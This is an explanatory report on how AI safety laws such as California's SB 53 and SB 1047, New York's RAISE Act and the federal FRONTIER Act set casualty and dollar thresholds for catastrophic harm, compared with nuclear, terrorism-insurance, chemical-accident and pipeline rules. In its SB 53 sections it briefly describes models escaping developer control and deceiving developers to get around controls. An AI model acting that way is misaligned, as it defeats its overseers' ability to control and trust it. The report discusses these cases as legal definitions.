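# Casualty and Dollar Thresholds for Catastrophic Harm in AI Law

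## What a severity threshold is and what depends on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risk, a statutory term whose definition centers on a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than one billion dollars of property damage. Each of these figures is a severity threshold, the size of harm, in casualties, money or another unit, at which a legal definition begins to apply.

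Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American statute on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two figures, and a bill in Congress also uses them. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) points out. In such laws, the severity threshold mainly determines which dangers a company has to study, document and disclose.

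### The parts of the definition

The wording of the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, has four working parts.

A severity threshold separates disasters from ordinary accidents by the size of the harm. Either casualties or dollar losses alone can meet it, so 51 deaths with no property loss would qualify, as would a loss of just over a billion dollars with no injuries.

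Those figures apply only to harm caused by the listed conduct. The harm counts if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It also counts if a model, acting without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

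The causal link requires that the developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, "materially contribute" to the deaths or losses, but it need not be the only cause.

The definition covers only foreseeable risks, meaning those a developer could have anticipated. The risk must also be "material", which excludes remote or trivial risks. The act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material".

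Suppose a model guides a group through synthesizing a nerve agent that could kill 60 people if the group released it in a railway station. A foreseeable and material risk of that event is a catastrophic risk. Changing one fact can take the risk outside the definition. If the likely toll is 30 deaths and little damage, the harm is too small. If 60 patients die because a hospital relied on the model for drug doses, the harm is large enough, but giving bad medical advice is not listed conduct. If the group used the model only to format its notes, the model made no material contribution. If the model only repeated a recipe that anyone could find in similar form in a textbook, the act expressly excludes the risk. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. One of its counting rules leaves falls in share value out of property damage.

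### Severity, probability and coverage

The thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars concern only how bad a harm would be. How likely the harm is and which companies the law covers are separate questions, though the three are easy to confuse.

A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance, over a year, of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths (10,000 × 0.001). A second model that will almost certainly contribute to 40 unconnected deaths in the same year has an expected toll four times as high, yet it falls outside SB 53's definition because no single incident comes near 50 casualties. The first model falls inside the definition if a 1-in-1,000 chance is "material". SB 53 sets no percentage for "material", so the developer has to make that judgment first and defend it later if the state disagrees.

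The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, handles probability more openly. It uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk, then adds a test of whether a developer has done enough to mitigate that risk. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of both. The test considers likelihood only for risks that meet the severity threshold, so it excludes a danger to 30 people however probable it is.

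Computing power and revenue determine which companies SB 53 covers and how heavy their duties are, regardless of how much harm their models could do. The act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company whose largest model used a tenth of that computing power has no duties under the act, even if the model could help to kill thousands of people. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

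The FRONTIER Act uses the figure of one billion dollars for two unrelated thresholds, which are easy to confuse. The first is the amount of property damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The second is for company spending: to count as a large frontier developer, a company must have spent at least one billion dollars on AI development over 36 months and have revenue of more than 50 million dollars.

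Lawmakers have made it easier to update the thresholds that determine which models and developers a law covers than the thresholds for severity. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, taking inflation into account among other factors, but not the severity thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

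### Duties that begin before any harm

Because the definition describes a risk, it applies mostly before anyone has been hurt. A developer has to assess whether its model could contribute to harm on this scale, document how it did so, and tell the public or the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains this early start by describing an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they respond too soon, they may entrench policies that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed. Compulsory disclosure is meant to produce the evidence in the meantime.

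The heaviest duty is the frontier AI framework, a document that a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow. It describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and manages risks from models it runs only in-house. It must also describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These differ from the severity threshold because the legislature fixed the size of the harm, but each developer decides which test results count as a warning of it. One company might measure how much a model improves a novice's chances of completing a step in making a pathogen, while another might use a different test and cutoff. So two developers can apply the same 50-casualty figure and reach different conclusions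 about similar models.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put all of this in the technical document, often called a system card, that developers commonly publish with a model.

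Companies may use some models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them at all. For these models, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore affects what the government learns, but the public can't obtain the summaries under the state's public records law because they are exempt.

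Incident reporting depends only partly on the severity threshold. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is reportable, but so is a single injury caused by theft of the model weights or loss of control of the model. No injury is necessary when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds still matter in that last case, but only to define the catastrophic risk that has increased.

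The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It would be hard to apply if the act did not define "catastrophic risk", because a company could reply that it had meant some other kind of catastrophe.

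The casualty and dollar thresholds affect individuals most directly through whistleblower protection. SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger, or that it has violated the act. An engineer who fears that a model will injure ten people, but sees no violation, gets no protection from this chapter. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, may still help. Unlike the rest of the act, the chapter covers a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

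### Neither a ban nor a rule of liability

SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer could find such a risk, summarize it in its transparency report and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed this. If the framework commits the company to holding such a model back, releasing it would violate the act, and the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The strength of the restraint therefore depends largely on what each company has promised and how much it minds weakening that promise publicly.

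The definition does not determine who pays after a disaster either. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue over harm from a model, and only the Attorney General can recover its civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The act leaves existing remedies in place, so a family that lost one member could bring an ordinary negligence claim without having to show 50 other casualties.

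A severity threshold can also help determine when a company must not deploy a model or when the government may restrict one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the version the legislature first passed in 2025, told companies not to deploy a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to 30 million dollars, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing if the developer asked for one, and violations would carry penalties of up to 10 million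 dollars per day. A draft bill proposed by the AI company Anthropic in 2026 would give courts a similar power through blocking orders. A threshold set too high leaves some dangers unreported under a disclosure law, and where the same figures limit a power to stop a model, it also prevents the government from acting on those dangers.

### The main instruments

New York changed its figures within a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definition. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety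 Measures Act* (2026). The bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same figures and postpones the framework and audit duties to January 1, 2028.

The figures first appeared in Congress in June 2026, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

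Secondary accounts of these definitions need checking against the legal texts. Roll Call described the June draft as covering "death or injury" of more than 50 people. The draft text in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) requires injuries to be serious, which excludes minor ones. Other summaries are out of date. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives thresholds of 100 or more people and at least one billion dollars, which were correct for the 2025 version but not for the version that takes effect in 2027.

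| Instrument | Date | Killed or seriously injured | Dollar figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed December 19, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced by the 2026 amendment |
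| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 27, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Bill, not enacted |

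## Casualty and dollar thresholds in law before AI

Legislators and regulators used casualty counts and dollar amounts to separate disasters from ordinary accidents long before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI. These older thresholds determine, for example, which defenses a reactor owner can raise in court, when the Treasury reimburses insurers, and which level of government must investigate a factory explosion. Most are far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars. For two of them, a well-known disaster that many people expected to qualify did not.

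### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. In 1966 Congress added a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", for accidents serious enough to justify making it easier for victims to sue. Congress left the numerical thresholds to the nuclear regulator. The regulator's criteria date from 1968 and are still in the federal regulations, published online as eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

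An accident has to pass two tests. The first concerns the release of radiation. It is met if someone off the site could have received a dose above a set limit, such as 20 rem to the whole body, or if the accident contaminated at least 100 square meters of property off the site above set levels. The second test concerns damage, and any one of these findings satisfies it:

- Within 30 days, five or more people off the site have died or gone into hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
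- One person has suffered, or probably will suffer, at least $2.5 million of damage off the site, or the total is at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people have each suffered, or probably will suffer, $5,000 or more of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

The casualty threshold counts deaths and hospital stays together, so two deaths and three hospital stays are enough. The third finding covers losses spread across many households. If 200 families lose $5,000 each, the accident qualifies even though the $1 million total is a fifth of the general $5 million figure. Damage includes the cost of cleaning up property, the loss of its use, and money people lose by taking sensible protective action, such as leaving the area.

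The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the finding, either on its own initiative or after a petition, and no court can review it. After a positive finding, victims do not have to prove negligence, defendants cannot argue that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims have longer to sue. Victims must still prove that they suffered harm, that the accident caused it, and how much it cost them.

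### Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, and the governor advised some people living within five miles to leave. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, though it accepted that the accident was "extraordinary" in the everyday sense.

The accident fell far short of the release test. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, less than a 250th of the whole-body limit. The NRC's staff also calculated doses for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and even these were generally about a tenth of the limits. Lawyers for local residents argued that the thyroid dose could reach the limit for a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary throughout the iodine releases. The commissioners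 replied that they would treat the limits as a guide to what counts as "substantial", with some allowance for error, but would not base a finding on a scenario so far from reality.

The commissioners never decided whether the accident passed the damage test. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which the commissioners found extremely difficult to quantify. It was also unclear whether Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation.

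Later payments show why the requirement to pass both tests mattered. By 2000, victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). The accident caused no reported deaths or injuries, yet the total was more than 14 times the $5 million figure. The payments also show that victims could recover money without the special finding, though without its legal advantages.

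Two public-interest groups petitioned for new criteria in 1979, and the NRC proposed three alternatives in 1985. Two of them replaced estimates of property damage with counts officials could make quickly, such as the number of people who had left their homes or lost their jobs. One of these also used a collective dose, the sum of every resident's individual dose, of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles. The NRC withdrew all three in 2000. It objected that the first two would lower the whole-body limit to 5 rem, a dose that does not normally make anyone ill, and that the third merged two tests that the statute keeps separate. It had also come to believe that experts could estimate the financial damage in time, and that an accident would probably reach the dollar figure before causing five casualties.

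Critics thought the test was too hard to meet. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote in 1980 that the criteria reflected "an outdated and overly relaxed view" of acceptable radiation. In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, the group's Wenonah Hauter accused the NRC of having been in denial about the accident since it happened.

### Terrorism insurance

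After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government repays insurers for part of their losses from an attack. The U.S. Treasury's text of the current statute, *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, sets three dollar thresholds that apply one after another.

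Before the government pays for losses from an attack, the Secretary of the Treasury must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary can't certify an attack unless it caused more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. The decision is final, and no court can review it. Even after certification, the government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a calendar year. Neither the government nor any insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.

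Between the second and third thresholds, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in losses would pay the first $200 million, and the government would pay 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million.

The first threshold applies to each attack separately, while the second applies to the combined losses from all certified attacks in a year. Three attacks that cost insurers $80 million each would together exceed $200 million. An attack that cost them $4 million would not count toward the total, however many others there were that year.

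The act has no casualty threshold. Deaths and injuries count only through the insurance claims they produce, and the act excludes health and life insurance. If a bomb injures an employee at work and a passer-by, the employee's workers' compensation claim counts toward the $5 million, but the passer-by's health insurance claim for the same injury does not.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

That exclusion mattered in April 2013, when two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. The bombers later shot and killed a police officer. Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*, citing state figures, put property and casualty losses at about $2.5 million, half of what certification required. Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023) put projected health care costs at about $22.8 million for 1,702 people. If health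 claims had counted, the total would have been about five times the threshold.

The Treasury never certified the attack. A spokesperson told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the department had reviewed the events and that the Secretary had not found an act of terrorism under the statute. Insurers later complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the Treasury had never explained its reasons, so it remains unclear whether the small insured loss was the reason.

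The lack of certification hurt some businesses and helped others. WGBH described a business owner with terrorism cover whose $9,000 claim failed because the government had not certified the attack. But many ordinary policies exclude terrorism only when the government has certified it, so businesses without terrorism cover could still claim. One attorney told Risk & Insurance that the outcome was "a win for policyholders", particularly small businesses.

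The government has never certified an attack or paid anything under the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

### Chemical accidents in the European Union

The European Union's Seveso III directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), regulates sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It is named after the Italian town contaminated by a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The directive defines a "major accident" as an event such as a major emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger to health or the environment. Member states must report an accident to the European Commission if it meets any one of the numerical criteria in Annex VI.

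Under the directive, a single death qualifies, as do injuries that put six people on the site in hospital for at least 24 hours each. Outside the site, one such injury is enough. The directive therefore counts injuries separately from deaths and gives more weight to injuries to neighbors than to workers, who have some connection with the hazard.

Annex VI measures disruption in person-hours. An evacuation qualifies if it lasts more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500. Fifty people evacuated for ten hours would meet this threshold. An evacuation of a thousand people for 90 minutes would be too short to qualify, even though it totals 1,500 person-hours. The threshold for cuts to drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service is 1,000 person-hours.

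The property damage thresholds are 2 million euros on the site and 500,000 euros outside it. The environmental thresholds include damage to half a hectare of legally protected habitat, 10 hectares of more widespread habitat such as farmland, or 10 kilometers of river. An accident also qualifies if it involves at least 5% of the quantity of a dangerous substance that places a site in the directive's stricter tier, or if its effects cross a national border.

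The authorities of the member state decide whether an accident meets the criteria. If it does, they only have to enter the details in a European database within a year, so that other countries can learn from the accident. This limited requirement helps explain why the thresholds are so low. Under Annex VI, member states should also report accidents and near misses below the thresholds if they are of particular technical interest for prevention.

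### China's four grades

China sorts industrial accidents into four grades. The State Council, the national cabinet, set the thresholds in its 2007 *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Production Safety Accidents*. An accident receives the highest grade it reaches on any of three measures.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Who investigates |
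|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | The State Council or a department it authorizes |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Provincial government |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | City government |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million | County government |

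The grade also affects the penalty. Under the Work Safety Law as amended in 2021, a company responsible for an ordinary accident faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million yuan, and a company responsible for an especially serious one faces a fine of 10 million to 20 million yuan. In the worst cases, the authorities can multiply the fine by two to five.

The regulations never add deaths to injuries. An accident with 29 deaths, 99 serious injuries and 99 million yuan of losses is graded as major because it falls just short of the top grade on all three measures. The grade can change if the toll rises within 30 days, or within seven days for road accidents and fires. The company must report the new figure, and a higher level of government may take over the investigation.

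Even a graded system does not distinguish between accidents that exceed the threshold for its top grade. The explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin in August 2015 killed 165 people, left eight missing and caused about 6.9 billion yuan of direct losses, almost 70 times the loss needed for the top grade.

### Keeping a dollar figure current

Inflation lowers the real value of any threshold a law sets as a fixed amount of money. The $5 million in the nuclear criteria has not changed since 1968, when it was worth about $45 million in 2024 prices, so an accident now needs to do only about a ninth as much real damage to reach it. Seveso III kept the euro amounts from the 1996 directive it replaced.

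The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act contains both fixed and changing dollar amounts. The $5 million threshold for certification dates from 2002 and would be nearly $9 million in 2024 if adjusted for consumer prices. The $200 million threshold was $100 million in 2015. Congress raised it by $20 million a year until 2020 and then left it there. The only large amount that changes by formula is the share of losses the industry is expected to bear, which helps determine how much of its payments the government must recover through insurance surcharges after an attack. That share follows the three-year average of insurers' combined deductibles, so it grows with their premiums. For 2025 it was about $53.3 billion, or the total insured loss if that was smaller.

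The Congressional Research Service reported that a House committee proposed in March 2026 to raise the federal terrorism insurance program's certification threshold to $10 million from 2029. Congress instead chose a Senate bill that extends the program to 2034 without changing the threshold. The House passed the bill 379 to 23 on December 8, 2026 (LegiList, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, 2026), and it then went to the President for signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026).

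Federal rules require gas pipeline operators to report any release of gas that causes a death, an injury that needs a hospital stay, or property damage above a set figure. Operators must telephone the authorities within an hour of confirming such an incident and send a written report within 30 days. Regulators set the property damage figure at $50,000 in 1984 and left it unchanged for more than 35 years, so operators had to report progressively smaller accidents as prices rose. The figure is now adjusted regularly for inflation.

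In 2021 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration raised the figure to $122,000, roughly matching inflation since 1984, and adopted a formula for yearly updates:

new threshold = old threshold × (new price index ÷ old price index)

The index is the average of US consumer prices over a calendar year. It rose from 304.7 in 2023 to 313.7 in 2024, which raised the threshold from $145,400 to $149,700 in July 2025. The 2021 change covered only gas, and the threshold for oil and other hazardous liquids stayed at $50,000.

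Gas prices, as well as general inflation, affected which leaks had to be reported. Property damage once included the value of the escaped gas, so a rise in the gas price could make a leak reportable when an identical leak a year earlier had not been. A 2010 rule excluded the cost of lost gas and added a separate threshold of three million cubic feet, which does not change with prices.

The best-known use of a billion-dollar threshold is in statistics. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a list of American weather and climate disasters that had each cost at least $1 billion. It counted 403 from 1980 to 2024 and stopped updating the list in 2025, after which the nonprofit Climate Central took it over. NOAA converted past losses into current prices before applying the threshold. A storm that cost $300 million in 1980 is therefore on the list, because the same loss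 would be about $1.14 billion in 2024 prices. Without this adjustment, the list would omit that storm but include an identical one in 2024, so inflation alone would make the number of disasters seem to rise.

Indexing to consumer prices corrects only part of this drift. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticized the series, points out that the country also has more buildings and wealth in the path of storms, so the same hurricane would cause more damage today than in 1980, even after adjusting for prices. Any law with a fixed damage threshold, indexed or not, faces the same effect as the value of what could be damaged grows.

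### Design choices

China's grades let the response grow with the harm, but they create three boundaries that officials and companies can dispute. SB 53 has only one boundary, so a risk of 51 deaths brings the same statutory duties as a risk of a million. Its dollar threshold is not indexed to inflation.

SB 53 also counts deaths and serious injuries together, as the nuclear criteria do. An accident with 20 deaths and 40 serious injuries has 60 casualties and exceeds California's threshold. China would grade the same accident "major" because of the deaths, but the injuries alone would make it only "relatively serious". A combined count is simpler, but it gives a death and a serious injury equal weight. For China's top grade, 30 deaths are equivalent to 100 serious injuries.

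If either casualties or dollar losses can meet a law's threshold, the law implies an exchange rate between them. In SB 53 the rate is about $20 million per casualty (a billion dollars divided by 50). In the nuclear criteria it is $1 million, in 1968 dollars. Nothing suggests that legislators meant these rates to value a life, but the rate affects which threshold an event is likely to reach first. The NRC, for example, predicted that a nuclear accident would reach the dollar threshold before the casualty one.

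Units other than money can make a decision faster. The NRC took more than a year to rule on Three Mile Island and never managed to price the damage. Within days of the accident, officials using a test like Seveso's could have multiplied the number of evacuees by the hours they were away. Person-hours and hectares also keep their meaning when prices rise, and they capture nonfatal harm that is hard to value in money. But someone has to choose a threshold for each unit, and there is no obvious reason to set it at 500 person-hours for an evacuation and 1,000 for a power cut.

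The older laws attach their lowest thresholds to their lightest duties. A single death requires a report under Seveso III or the pipeline rules, whereas SB 53 sets far higher thresholds for duties that are also mainly about disclosure. The comparison is imperfect because the older thresholds mostly apply to accidents that have already happened, when officials can count the injured and add up the costs. SB 53 requires developers to study harm that may never occur, and a duty to study every way a general-purpose model might contribute to one death would have almost no limit.

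There is no public record that the drafters of the AI laws took their figures from any of these earlier thresholds. Some of the numbers match but measure different things. The 50 people in the nuclear criteria must each have lost at least $5,000, and NOAA used its billion-dollar threshold only to decide whether to include a storm on a list.

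## 2024: California's SB 1047, mass casualties and 500 million dollars

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill than his later SB 53, on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against a short list of disasters and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

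LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The first and last both include the $500 million figure, but the wording around it changed a good deal.

### The first definition

In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it, the central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of these harms, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model:

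- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

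Casualties appeared only in the item on weapons. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 300 patients but did $80 million of damage would fall below the $500 million threshold and could count only as a threat of comparable severity.

This definition determined which models were exempt from most of the bill's duties. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If it could, the developer certified this to the state. Otherwise, the developer needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. A capability counted even if outside experts had to train the model further to bring it out.

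By April 16 the bill had a slightly different title, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and a new name for the exemption, but the list of harms was the same.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The main rewrite came in June, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains most of it. The bill had used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", defining the second only by reference to the first. The committee kept "critical harm" and wrote the duties in terms of a model's risk of causing or enabling it. It also removed the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before the model existed. Developers would now have duties for every model large enough for the bill to cover, and the severity threshold described the harm those duties were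 meant to prevent.

The committee removed the test of whether the harm would be much harder to cause without the model. Under that test, it said, the bill might not have covered a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee added an exclusion for publicly accessible information instead.

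The June amendments also added mass casualties to the items on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. The committee gave no reason for the change, but it meant the bill covered cases like the hospital example.

The table compares the introduced bill with the final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor.

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm |
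| Link to the model | Harm significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a version derived from it |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it |
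| Autonomous conduct | At least $500 million of damage from conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Other harms | Threats of comparable severity | Grave harms of comparable severity |
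| Combining incidents | Single or multiple related cyberattacks | "A cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" |
| Publicly available information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere |
| Inflation | No adjustment | Yearly adjustment from 2026 |

The final wording was broader about casualties but narrower about the model's role in the harm. For example, a model that only wrote a persuasive email for a hacker would probably not have counted as giving "precise instructions" for the attack that followed.

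### What the thresholds left open

No version of the definition discussed here put a number on "mass casualties" or made clear whether injuries counted along with deaths. Neither the Assembly committee's analysis nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's discussion of the harms explains why. One possible reason is that the phrase at first applied only to weapons of mass destruction, where drafters could expect the toll to far exceed any threshold they might set. The missing number mattered more once the phrase also covered cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, which might kill five people or fifteen, because a court would have had to decide whether that was enough. Without a number, the bill also didn't imply how many casualties were equivalent to a given dollar amount of damage, as SB 53 does.

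The bill did not define "damage" either. Fortune (2024) described the threshold as property damage above $500 million, but the bill's dollar thresholds did not include the word "property". If a cyberattack closed a port for two weeks, the shipping companies' lost business might therefore have counted toward the threshold.

The clause on harms of comparable severity made the list open-ended. Suppose a model helped a group to blow up a dam with ordinary explosives, killing hundreds of people downstream. Only this clause could cover the deaths, because the group would have used no weapon of mass destruction or cyberattack, and humans would have been in control throughout. The clause might also have covered a radiological device that killed nobody but left a city center unusable, because the item on weapons required mass casualties. But developers could not tell in advance exactly which harms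 they had to consider. SB 53 has a closed list instead.

SB 1047 made it easier than SB 53 does to combine harm from separate incidents. Ten related cyberattacks on water companies, each doing $60 million of damage, would together have passed the $500 million threshold. The final text replaced "multiple related incidents" with "series of cyberattacks" but did not define a series, so it was unclear whether the attacks needed the same attacker or only the same method. The item on autonomous conduct did not mention incidents, so on a literal reading, a model that stole $5,000 from each of 100,000 people could have reached the threshold.

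The final text would have adjusted the $500 million threshold each year from January 1, 2026, in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The introduced bill and the April 16 version had no such rule, but the bill had one by June. A state agency could have updated the computing thresholds for coverage every year from 2027, but it could not have changed the definition of critical harm.

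### Where the $500 million came from

The $500 million figure was in the bill when Wiener introduced it. No reason for choosing it appears in the Assembly committee's analysis, the Senate committee's discussion of the harms or the sponsors' account of the August amendments.

Wiener explained the coverage threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes him as saying that the largest models so far had probably used about a tenth as much. He argued that tests had found warning signs in those models, so it was prudent to test larger ones before release. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same computing figure. There was no comparable argument for the $500 million. The Senate committee treated the amount as a sign of the bill's narrow scope, calling the "level of potential carnage" it required substantial.

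In the Senate analysis, the only direct challenge to the $500 million figure came from a supporter of the bill, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It called the figure "remarkably high" and said developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. A developer can test whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a power company's software. But the cost of a real attack also depends on how many companies use that software and how fast they recover, and testing the model reveals little about either. The institute asked the legislature to drop the dollar figure for cyberattacks and criminal conduct, and to count property damage from weapons of mass destruction, but the legislature did neither.

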